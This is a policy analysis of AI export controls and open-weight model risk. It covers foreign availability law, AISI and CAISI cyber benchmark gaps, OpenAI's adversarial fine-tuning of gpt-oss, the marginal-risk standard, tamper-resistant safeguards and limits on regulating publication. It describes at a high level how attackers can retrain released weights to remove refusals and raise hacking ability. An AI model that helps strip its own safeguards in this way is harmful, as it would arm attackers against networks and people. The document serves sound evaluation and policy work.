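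Nationality is a poor guide to what someone intends to do, and ACE relies on it less than the June 2026 letter did. ACE gives more weight to where the recipient is and whether it acts for a government, so a Chinese citizen who works for a private company in Boston can generally receive controlled technology under the exception. This approach is better, but it still misses a lot. ACE's country rules don't stop an American company from selling hacking tools to a private spyware maker in Israel or Greece. To block the sale, the exporter would have to know or have reason to know about the misuse, or BIS would have to put the buyer on the Entity List, as it did with NSO Group years after the first reports about Pegasus. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model can close a customer's account as soon as it sees an attack.

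## How far do open-weight models undercut a control on closed ones?

If Anthropic or OpenAI turns an attacker away, the attacker can download an open-weight model instead. This is the foreign availability problem, and US rules include a procedure for deciding when it makes a control pointless.

### The legal test

Part 768 of the EAR sets out the procedure for removing a control because of foreign availability. Foreign availability exists when a non-US source can supply a country with an item of comparable quality, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. An exporter submits evidence of this to BIS, or one of BIS's technical advisory committees certifies it. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the Secretary agrees, BIS removes the control unless the President finds that this would harm national security. A President who makes that finding must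 try to get the supplying countries to restrict the item themselves, and has six months to succeed, with a possible twelve-month extension.

Open weights easily meet the quantity condition, since anyone can get a copy. But the timetable suits machine tools better than AI models. Open-weight models match a closed one on cyber tasks within months, so the Secretary's decision could take about as long as that catching up, and a presidential override could last much longer.

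Part 768 also covers only items that BIS controls for national security reasons. BIS put its license requirement for weights in section 742.6, which deals with regional stability. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on an end-use rule and on the emerging technology statute. As part 768 is worded, a developer could not have used it against either one.

The emerging technology statute has a looser test. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(a)(2), officials who identify technologies for control must take into account:

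- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how controls would affect its development in the United States
- how effectively controls would limit its spread to foreign countries

The statute requires public notice and comment but sets no threshold, so officials could find that comparable foreign technology exists and still impose a control. Lutnick's letter did not explain how Commerce had weighed any of the three factors. The second factor deserves more attention than it gets, because a foreign customer cut off from an American model may switch to a Chinese one, and the American developer would lose that revenue to a Chinese competitor.

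### When is one model comparable to another?

Under part 768, a foreign item is comparable if it has the characteristics the control list specifies and resembles the controlled item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life. Officials also consider any other attribute relevant to the control's purpose.

The first of these conditions gives an odd result when applied to ECCN 4E091, which specified $10^{26}$ training operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and that xAI's closed model Grok 4 took $5 \times 10^{26}$, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a tie given the margins of error. Read literally, the rule would treat the two models as not comparable because the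 Chinese developer reached the same ability with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute.

If a government controls weights because of what they can do in an attack, it should compare open and closed models on hacking tasks. It then has to decide which tasks count and how reliably a model must complete them. Whether a comparable open model exists depends on both choices.

### Results on cyber tasks

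In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the gap in cyber capability between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

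One part of the test used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Someone with a technical background but little security experience can usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A low token limit could have hidden a difference between the models, but AISI found that the same models matched with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

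The other part used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field in cyber even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, a result that AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months does not include. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

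In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight developers have caught up in time. They may not have caught up in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of $L$ months means that the frontier model handles tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/4.7}$$

which is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. With AISI's older estimate of an eight-month doubling time, the 2025 lag gives factors of 1.7 to 2.4. These are rough figures from different sets of tasks, but they show how a lag can shrink in months while the distance in ability stays the same or grows.

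CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. CAISI scored the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. Only one benchmark, a set of 285 difficult security challenges, tested hacking. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it at 32 percent, using a subset of the challenges. Opus 4.6 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. CAISI did not convert the hacking result into a lag in months.

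CAISI combines benchmarks with a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability score $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so the probability that a model solves a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\theta - \delta)/400}}$$

V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

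CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and with Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber ability. Z.ai was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. In 2025, CAISI had found the opposite for DeepSeek, which lagged most in software engineering and cyber.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 but remained well behind the best closed models. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and scores how far it gets toward a complete attack on each. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards for these capability tests. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks.

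### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot did publish them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results, and the lag they imply depends heavily on which result is used.

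Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI had reported less than four months earlier that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 looks somewhat further behind when measured by average progress. On average it reached step 17, close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which is between five and six months older. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison (CAISI's earlier assessment had given GLM-5.2 21 percent). But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on the test, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. This gap can't be described as a lag in months, because Kimi K3 had not yet achieved that outcome.

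Whether one completion in ten makes Kimi K3 "comparable" depends on the target. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At a success rate of $p = 0.1$ per attempt, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. At $p = 0.6$, the rate of one of the best closed models, three are enough. Making 22 attempts is practical against a small company that nobody is watching, or spread over many such companies, but it is a poor substitute for a higher success rate against a network whose defenders notice the failures. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate $p$ precisely.

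Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which in its own tests came close to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cyber benchmark and trailed it on two others. *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, a Reuters story in The Standard, gives Z.ai's figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 percent against 78.0 percent. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these results when Z.ai announced them.

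An outside estimate, from Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, is less favorable to Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on the index but only matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Even so, Z.ai's own figures show the same pattern that the institutes found in Kimi K3, in which the open-weight model has nearly caught up at finding flaws but is much weaker at turning them into working attacks.

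In two private tests, open-weight models did worse on the more complex tasks. The company Vals had models break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarizes a WIRED report. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 did better on short technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets.

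The hardest published test is Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. AISI has reported results on it only for models from OpenAI, and none yet for open-weight models.

### Why do the estimates differ?

| Source | Open-weight model | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
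| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, on average | General ability | 4 months |

Much of the variation in estimates of the gap between open and closed models comes from the choice of tasks. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in late 2025, scored 89.3 percent on a test of general knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40 percent, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5. An index made up mostly of knowledge and mathematics tests would greatly understate the gap in hacking.

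The estimated lag also depends on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as models released only two months earlier. CAISI, which estimated a lag of eight months, committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. CAISI's estimate is therefore more believable, at least for general ability.

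Testers vary in how hard they try to get the best performance from a model. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI limited the tokens per task and ran every model in the same simple program. An attacker with a few weeks could build better tools around an open-weight model, though closed models would gain from better tools too.

The least obvious reason estimates of the lag disagree is the choice of reference model. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to one Anthropic model on short tasks and to an older one on cyber ranges, which accounts for the whole difference between four months and seven. Estimates also differ depending on whether they average the lag over time or measure it at a single point. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a month every month until someone releases a better one.

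All these figures measure how long ago the best closed models reached the level open models are at now. A government deciding on a control needs to know how long open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed models. These two periods can be very different after a sudden jump in closed models' capability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks because it matched Opus 4.6, and that figure would be the same if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

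### What does it take to run the largest open models?

The memory needed to run a model depends mainly on its size. Irregular puts GLM-5.2 at 750 billion parameters. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, and Forkast (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion.

| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | Memory at half a byte |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 750 GB | 375 GB |
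| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1,130 gigabytes of fast memory, and one with eight of the newer B300s has about 2,300. GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter fits on a single H200 server, with room left for the text it is working on. CAISI ran it in that format and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, so the compression seems to have little effect on its performance. V4 Pro needs one B300 server or two H200 servers. Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter needs at least two B300 servers. A more heavily compressed version would fit on one but would probably lose some ability.

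V4 Pro uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. This does not much reduce the memory it needs, because the model uses different parameters for different tokens and all of them have to be loaded.

A server like this costs several hundred thousand dollars, but an attacker can rent one by the hour or pay a company that already hosts the model. AISI calculates that, at the developers' list prices, a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either of the two Claude models. The hosting company could in principle watch for abuse, so an attacker who wants privacy has to rent or own the hardware. That requirement mainly deters amateurs.

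### What is a lag of a few months worth?

Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) argues that open weights have already defeated the American approach. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June letter to Anthropic, anyone could download it, and no export order could restrict it. On this view, a license requirement for closed weights inconveniences honest customers and delays an attacker by a few months at most.

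GLM-5.2 is a weaker example than it sounds, because it was level with Opus 4.6, not with the two models Commerce had restricted, and it scored less than half as much as the older Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But open models do undercut the control for ordinary attacks. An attacker can already use Kimi K3 to break into small, badly defended networks, and a control on frontier weights will not prevent that. Open models can also exploit a familiar weakness in how companies deliver updates. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that a browser maker had published but not yet delivered to users.

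AISI regards the same lag as "preparation time" for defenders who get the strongest closed models first. New attack abilities do the most damage when they first appear, because the flaws they can find have not yet been fixed. Some evidence suggests that early access helps. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview in April. According to the summary, they disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than expected based on a comparison with Chinese firms, but only about 40 percent more based on a comparison with large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the companies, so part of the gain may be due to differences between them and the comparison firms.

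Lee's result complicates this reading. Attackers can learn from every published patch where a flaw was, then use an open-weight model against anyone who has not yet installed it. Defenders who use their early access to find thousands of flaws therefore also create thousands of brief opportunities for attackers with weaker models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, asked at the end of October whether he had underestimated their cyber risk, after a run of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". He expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). If he is right, open-weight models will match today's closed ones well before defenders have finished patching.

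Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

The preparation-time argument is the better of the two for the newest abilities, such as building a complete attack on a well-protected browser, where the best open-weight model the institutes have tested never succeeded. The argument supports keeping frontier weights away from attackers, but it does not yet justify an export control. Nearly all of the lag between closed and open-weight models exists because American developers choose not to publish their best models. A license requirement adds something only if the weights would otherwise have leaked or been sent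 abroad during those months. The lag is therefore the most time that a control on closed weights could protect, and distillation can shorten it without anyone moving the weights.

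## What do adversarial fine-tuning tests show about open-weight releases?

Testing an open-weight model as released understates the risk of publishing it, because an attacker can retrain it first. Testers therefore use adversarial fine-tuning to estimate the most that a capable adversary could do with the weights. They retrain the model for harmful tasks and measure what the new version can do.

OpenAI ran adversarial fine-tuning tests before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. One of the biology tests shows how misleading it can be to test only the released version. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it scored above OpenAI's baseline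 for human experts, which was about 20 percent. Retraining made much less difference in hacking, for reasons that may not hold for newer models.

### The parts of an assessment

A tester has to make five choices, each of which can change the conclusion. The table lists the choices OpenAI made for the cyber half of its study.

| Part | What the tester decides | OpenAI's choice for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
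| Assumed attacker | Who retrains the model, and how skilled they are | A technical team with strong training tools that could not build such a model from scratch |
| Training budget | How much they can spend | A seven-figure dollar sum in processor time, as an example |
| Cyber tasks | What the retrained model has to do | Hacking exercises and five simulated networks |
| Comparison models | What counts as a high score | o3, a closed OpenAI model |
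| Decision rule | Which result would count against release | Reaching "High" on OpenAI's own risk scale |

The budget was large for a model of this size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the budget in the test. The imagined attacker could perhaps have paid for the computing to train a similar model from scratch, and lacked mainly the data and expertise. The same money would buy far less retraining of a model as large as Kimi K3, so a fixed dollar budget is a harsher test for small models than for large ones.

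### What OpenAI found

Wallace and colleagues first retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero without hurting its score on a general science test. They then tried to make it better at hacking, using the training methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges were mostly of high-school and college difficulty and covered areas such as cryptography and web applications. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could use a terminal with standard security tools and browse the web, though OpenAI blocked pages that contained solutions.

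The extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. On the five simulated networks, every model scored zero when working unaided. The study reports some successes when the models got hints, while the model card reports none. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the study and the released version for the model card, which may explain the difference.

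OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High capability level in cybersecurity. High is the level below Critical and covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High.

Retraining gpt-oss did little to raise its cyber scores. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing also added little, since the retrained model made no attempt to browse in 74 percent of cases and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so a little more training on hacking exercises did not fix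 the failures.

This explanation limits how far the result applies. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks, interpreted tool feedback correctly and recovered from failed approaches. gpt-oss lacked much the same skills. A model that already has them might gain a lot from specialized hacking practice, or it might have little left to learn. The gpt-oss study doesn't show which, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning adds little to hacking ability in general.

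Wallace and colleagues also tried cheaper ways to raise the score, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Simple repetition did more. They modeled the share of challenges solved at least once in $k$ attempts as

$$P(k) = 1 - (1 - p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is again the success rate of a single attempt and $\alpha$ allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, then 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones. From their data they estimated that solving 75 percent of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. An attacker could afford that while searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but probably not on a live network.

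The study's training set contained no real zero-days, so it provides little evidence of how well a retrained model would find new flaws in real software. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. In cyber, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study offers no direct evidence on whether gpt-oss gave hackers capabilities that existing open-weight models lacked.

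Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) partly fills the second gap, because Meta used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison for one of its own models. Of the 40 challenges in Cybench, gpt-oss-120b solved 11, Qwen3-Coder solved 10 and Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. None of them fully broke into any of ten practice machines. On these tests, gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as Qwen3-Coder, though Meta did not retrain any of the three models.

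### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to three outside reviewers: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has published on AI hacking agents. OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. In response, it added protocol-debugging data to the biology training, separated refusals from real failures in its reporting, and tested the model with stronger tools in cyber. It declined to use such tools in every test because it expected little gain.

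METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and its account is less favorable. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account before publication. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR thinks OpenAI fully met five of its six urgent requests.

The sixth was for clear criteria defining the High level, and OpenAI met it only in part. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. It later told METR that it had fixed thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Without published criteria, an outsider can check the scores but not the verdict. That may be tolerable for a company's internal decision, but a public rule could hardly work that way, since a developer that failed would want to know which criteria it had not met.

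METR also notes that the study left out attackers who start from a model someone else has improved. A company might heavily retrain an open-weight model for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which a criminal could then use. METR's example is a biology start-up, but a security firm that publishes a model for penetration testing would raise the same problem. The criminal's own budget would no longer limit the capability they could get, because the company would already have paid for the retraining.

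### Who has tested later models?

Few assessments of later open-weight models include retraining. CAISI states that its July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 did not include any version with the built-in refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Leaving the refusals in probably had little effect on the exploit-building scores, because GLM-5.2 did not refuse those tasks. Specialized training might have affected them more. CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber capability therefore applies to the model as Z.ai released it. An attacker can retrain GLM-5.2 much more freely than a closed model, so the effective lag may be shorter.

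UK AISI and CAISI published their test results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They describe the tests as preliminary, say that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, and do not mention retraining. An outside laboratory needs the weights to retrain a model, and it gets them on the same day as everyone else unless the developer shares them early.

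Meta deliberately left retraining out of its Code World Model assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That reason is weak because, as Wallace and colleagues note, people already publish "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so a criminal with no training expertise can download one that somebody else has altered. Meta acknowledges that malicious fine-tuning would give a fuller picture and says it intends to include it in future.

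Muse Glimmer, a more recent release from August 2026, is small enough to run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Meta's model card, carried on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, rates its cyber risk as "Moderate or lower (inferred)" because it is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which received the same rating. The inference is reasonable for the model as shipped if Meta rated Muse Spark without counting the safeguards of its hosted service, which a downloaded model does not have. Even then, the rating does not cover capabilities that someone could add to Muse Glimmer by retraining it.

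| Model | Tester | Retrained for harm? | What the tester published |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Yes, for biology and cyber | Methods in outline, scores, response to reviewers |
| Code World Model | Meta | No | Cyber scores beside three other open-weight models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | No | Capability and safeguard scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, as a comparison for GLM-5.2 | No | Capability scores, with one cyber score estimated |
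| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | None mentioned | Preliminary cyber scores |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Unclear | A cyber rating inferred from Muse Spark 1.0, on Hugging Face |

The most capable models in the table are the ones without a published worst-case estimate, though a developer or government may have made such estimates privately.

### The marginal-risk standard

Both OpenAI and Meta justified publication partly by comparison with what people could already download. This is the marginal-risk standard. It asks how much a release adds to the harm that existing models make possible, and it ignores the total. If $s$ is a model's score on some test of dangerous ability, the quantity of interest is

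$$m = s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{best available}}$$

and the release passes if $m$ is small.

The case for this standard is again the foreign availability argument that keeping a model private prevents almost no harm if an attacker can already download an equally capable one.

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that scores at most 5 points above the best existing open-weight model on a hacking test. Suppose also that the best open-weight model today scores 40, and that experts think a score of 60 would make serious attacks much easier.

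| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 49 | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 53 | 4 | 13 |
| Fourth | 58 | 5 | 18 |
| Fifth | 62 | 4 | 22 |

All five releases pass, and each developer can truthfully say that it added very little, but together the releases exceed the level that worried the experts. If each release came from a different company, no company has a record of repeatedly coming close to the limit.

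Open-weight releases are judged against a baseline that rises as new models are published. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, including in cyber. By July 2026, Moonshot had Kimi K3, which could complete The Last Ones. The baseline can even change during a single assessment. SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 in biology and found gpt-oss generally stronger. Before OpenAI had finished, two other Chinese developers published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. The addition was fair, but a few weeks' delay had made the same weights look safer. Meta later included gpt-oss in its own baseline.

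Wallace and colleagues recognize the problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The marginal standard fails when many developers advance in small steps, but in the example, a ceiling of 60 would have stopped the fifth release. A ceiling fails when a single developer ignores it. Once a developer in another country publishes a model that scores 62, a company that stays at 59 gives up business for little gain in safety.

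### Can weights be made to resist retraining?

A developer could avoid much of this if it could publish weights that nobody could retrain for harm. Ordinary safeguards are far from sufficient, because anyone with the weights can delete any filter and, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss, train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Researchers have therefore proposed training models with tamper-resistant safeguards, so that later attempts to fine-tune the models for certain tasks fail or require far more resources. Wallace and colleagues mention that developers will probably need such safeguards for future releases, but do not present them as a protection that gpt-oss already had.

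Anyone who claims that a safeguard is tamper-resistant has to state how much retraining it withstood. A safeguard that survives a day of retraining may fail after a month, or against a method its designers did not try. Attackers can study the published weights for as long as they like, while the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Cyber safeguards face a further difficulty because developers want customers to be able to tune open models for programming. A safeguard would have to allow training on how to find and fix bugs but block training on how to find and exploit them, even though the two kinds of training mostly overlap.

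Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. This suits biology better. Much of what a would-be bioterrorist lacks is specific knowledge about pathogens and laboratory procedures, and a developer can find and remove the documents that contain it. The model loses little that most customers want.

Even in biology, partial filtering may not achieve much. OpenAI screened out hazardous biological material when it trained gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the models did about equally well on biology. This is a weak test of filtering because OpenAI halved those other datasets rather than removing them, but it provides no evidence that the cut helped.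 Retrained gpt-oss also improved substantially with web browsing, which suggests that an attacker can restore some missing knowledge by giving the model a search tool.

Developers have no comparable set of documents to remove in cyber. A model finds flaws by reading code closely, predicting what the code will do and testing the prediction, all of which programmers want it to do. A developer could filter out exploit code and hacking manuals, but a model that understands memory management and can use a debugger could work out much of what they contain. The failures of gpt-oss support this, since it mostly lacked persistence and skill with tools. Filtering out hacking ability would mean removing much of what makes the model good at programming.

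### Using such a test as a condition

A regulator with the legal power could require an adversarial fine-tuning test before a developer publishes weights. The same test would suit a license for closed weights, because a foreign buyer who receives the weights can retrain the model too. The regulator would set and publish the assumed attacker, the budget and the failing score in advance, which would answer METR's main complaint. The developer would give the weights to a government laboratory some weeks before the planned release, and the laboratory would report the model's absolute score and its gain over existing open models.

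The reliability of the result depends on the testers' skill at retraining the model. OpenAI used its best internal methods, which a government laboratory may not have. An unskilled tester will underestimate the worst case and pass a model that it should have failed. The developer has the skill but also an interest in passing, so it should probably retrain the model under the laboratory's supervision and leave the final tests to the laboratory.

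A passing result also goes out of date because, although the published weights stay the same, people find better ways to train them, build better tools around them and pay less to run them for longer. AISI's experiments with token budgets showed that longer runs alone can considerably improve a model's performance. The price of making 367 attempts, as in OpenAI's estimate, might discourage an attacker now but become trivial if it fell by 90 percent.

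For an export license this is manageable, because officials can set an expiry date and test again before any further transfer. Nobody can withdraw published weights after a bad retest. A release condition would therefore need a safety margin. Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous and better methods add about 4 points a year to what an attacker can get from a given model. A pass that should hold for three years then requires a score of no more than

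$$60 - 3 \times 4 = 48$$

on the day of release. The right margin is hard to know, because nobody seems to have retested an old open-weight model each year with the newest methods to see how fast its worst case rises. A government laboratory could start with gpt-oss, whose weights are public and whose 2025 results would serve as the first data point.

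## Can a government control the publication of weights?

A government can make developers pass a test before they publish weights only if it has legal power over publication. US export law exempts published material, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far BIS or Congress could change that exemption. China's government has no comparable obstacle. In October 2026 it proposed to treat the open release of the largest Chinese models as an export that needs a license, although it promised to grant the license automatically.

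### The exclusion for published material

Section 734.3(b)(3) lists published material among the things BIS does not regulate, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* sets out the exclusion. The exclusion applies whether weights count as technology or software. A developer that made every downloader promise not to share the file might not qualify, because the exclusion requires that nothing restrict further distribution.

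ECCN 4E091 followed this rule and exempted open models. BIS's reasons for the exemption would no longer apply if open models became dangerous enough. Reddie gives a more practical reason, that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication, but this is not an argument against stopping the first publication.

In June 2026, Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from letting even one Canadian use Fable 5 without a license. Under the exclusion as worded in section 734.7, however, Anthropic could have removed the weights from BIS's jurisdiction by posting them publicly for anyone to download. Commerce would almost certainly have contested this, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons not to try it.

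To control open releases of weights, BIS would need a new control list entry, since it removed the old one in November. It would also have to add weights to the exceptions in section 734.7 and specify that posting a file online counts as an export. The EAR already does all of this for some encryption software. A second exception, which BIS added in January 2020, covers computer files that let a machine make a gun (eCFR). BIS could therefore probably act without a new statute. Emergency economic powers would be a worse basis, because the law that grants them bars the President from using them to restrict "informational materials".

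### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license, and he sued.

The government had moved encryption to the EAR by the time *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* reached the federal appeals court for the western states. In 1999 a panel of that court ruled 2–1 that Bernstein's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that there was no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants could not go to court. It did not decide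 whether object code, the version a machine runs, has the same protection.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a license for the same text in electronic form. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still contained a note exempting printed encryption source code. Such an exemption is useful only for material short enough to print. At 500 numbers to a page, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would fill 810 million pages.

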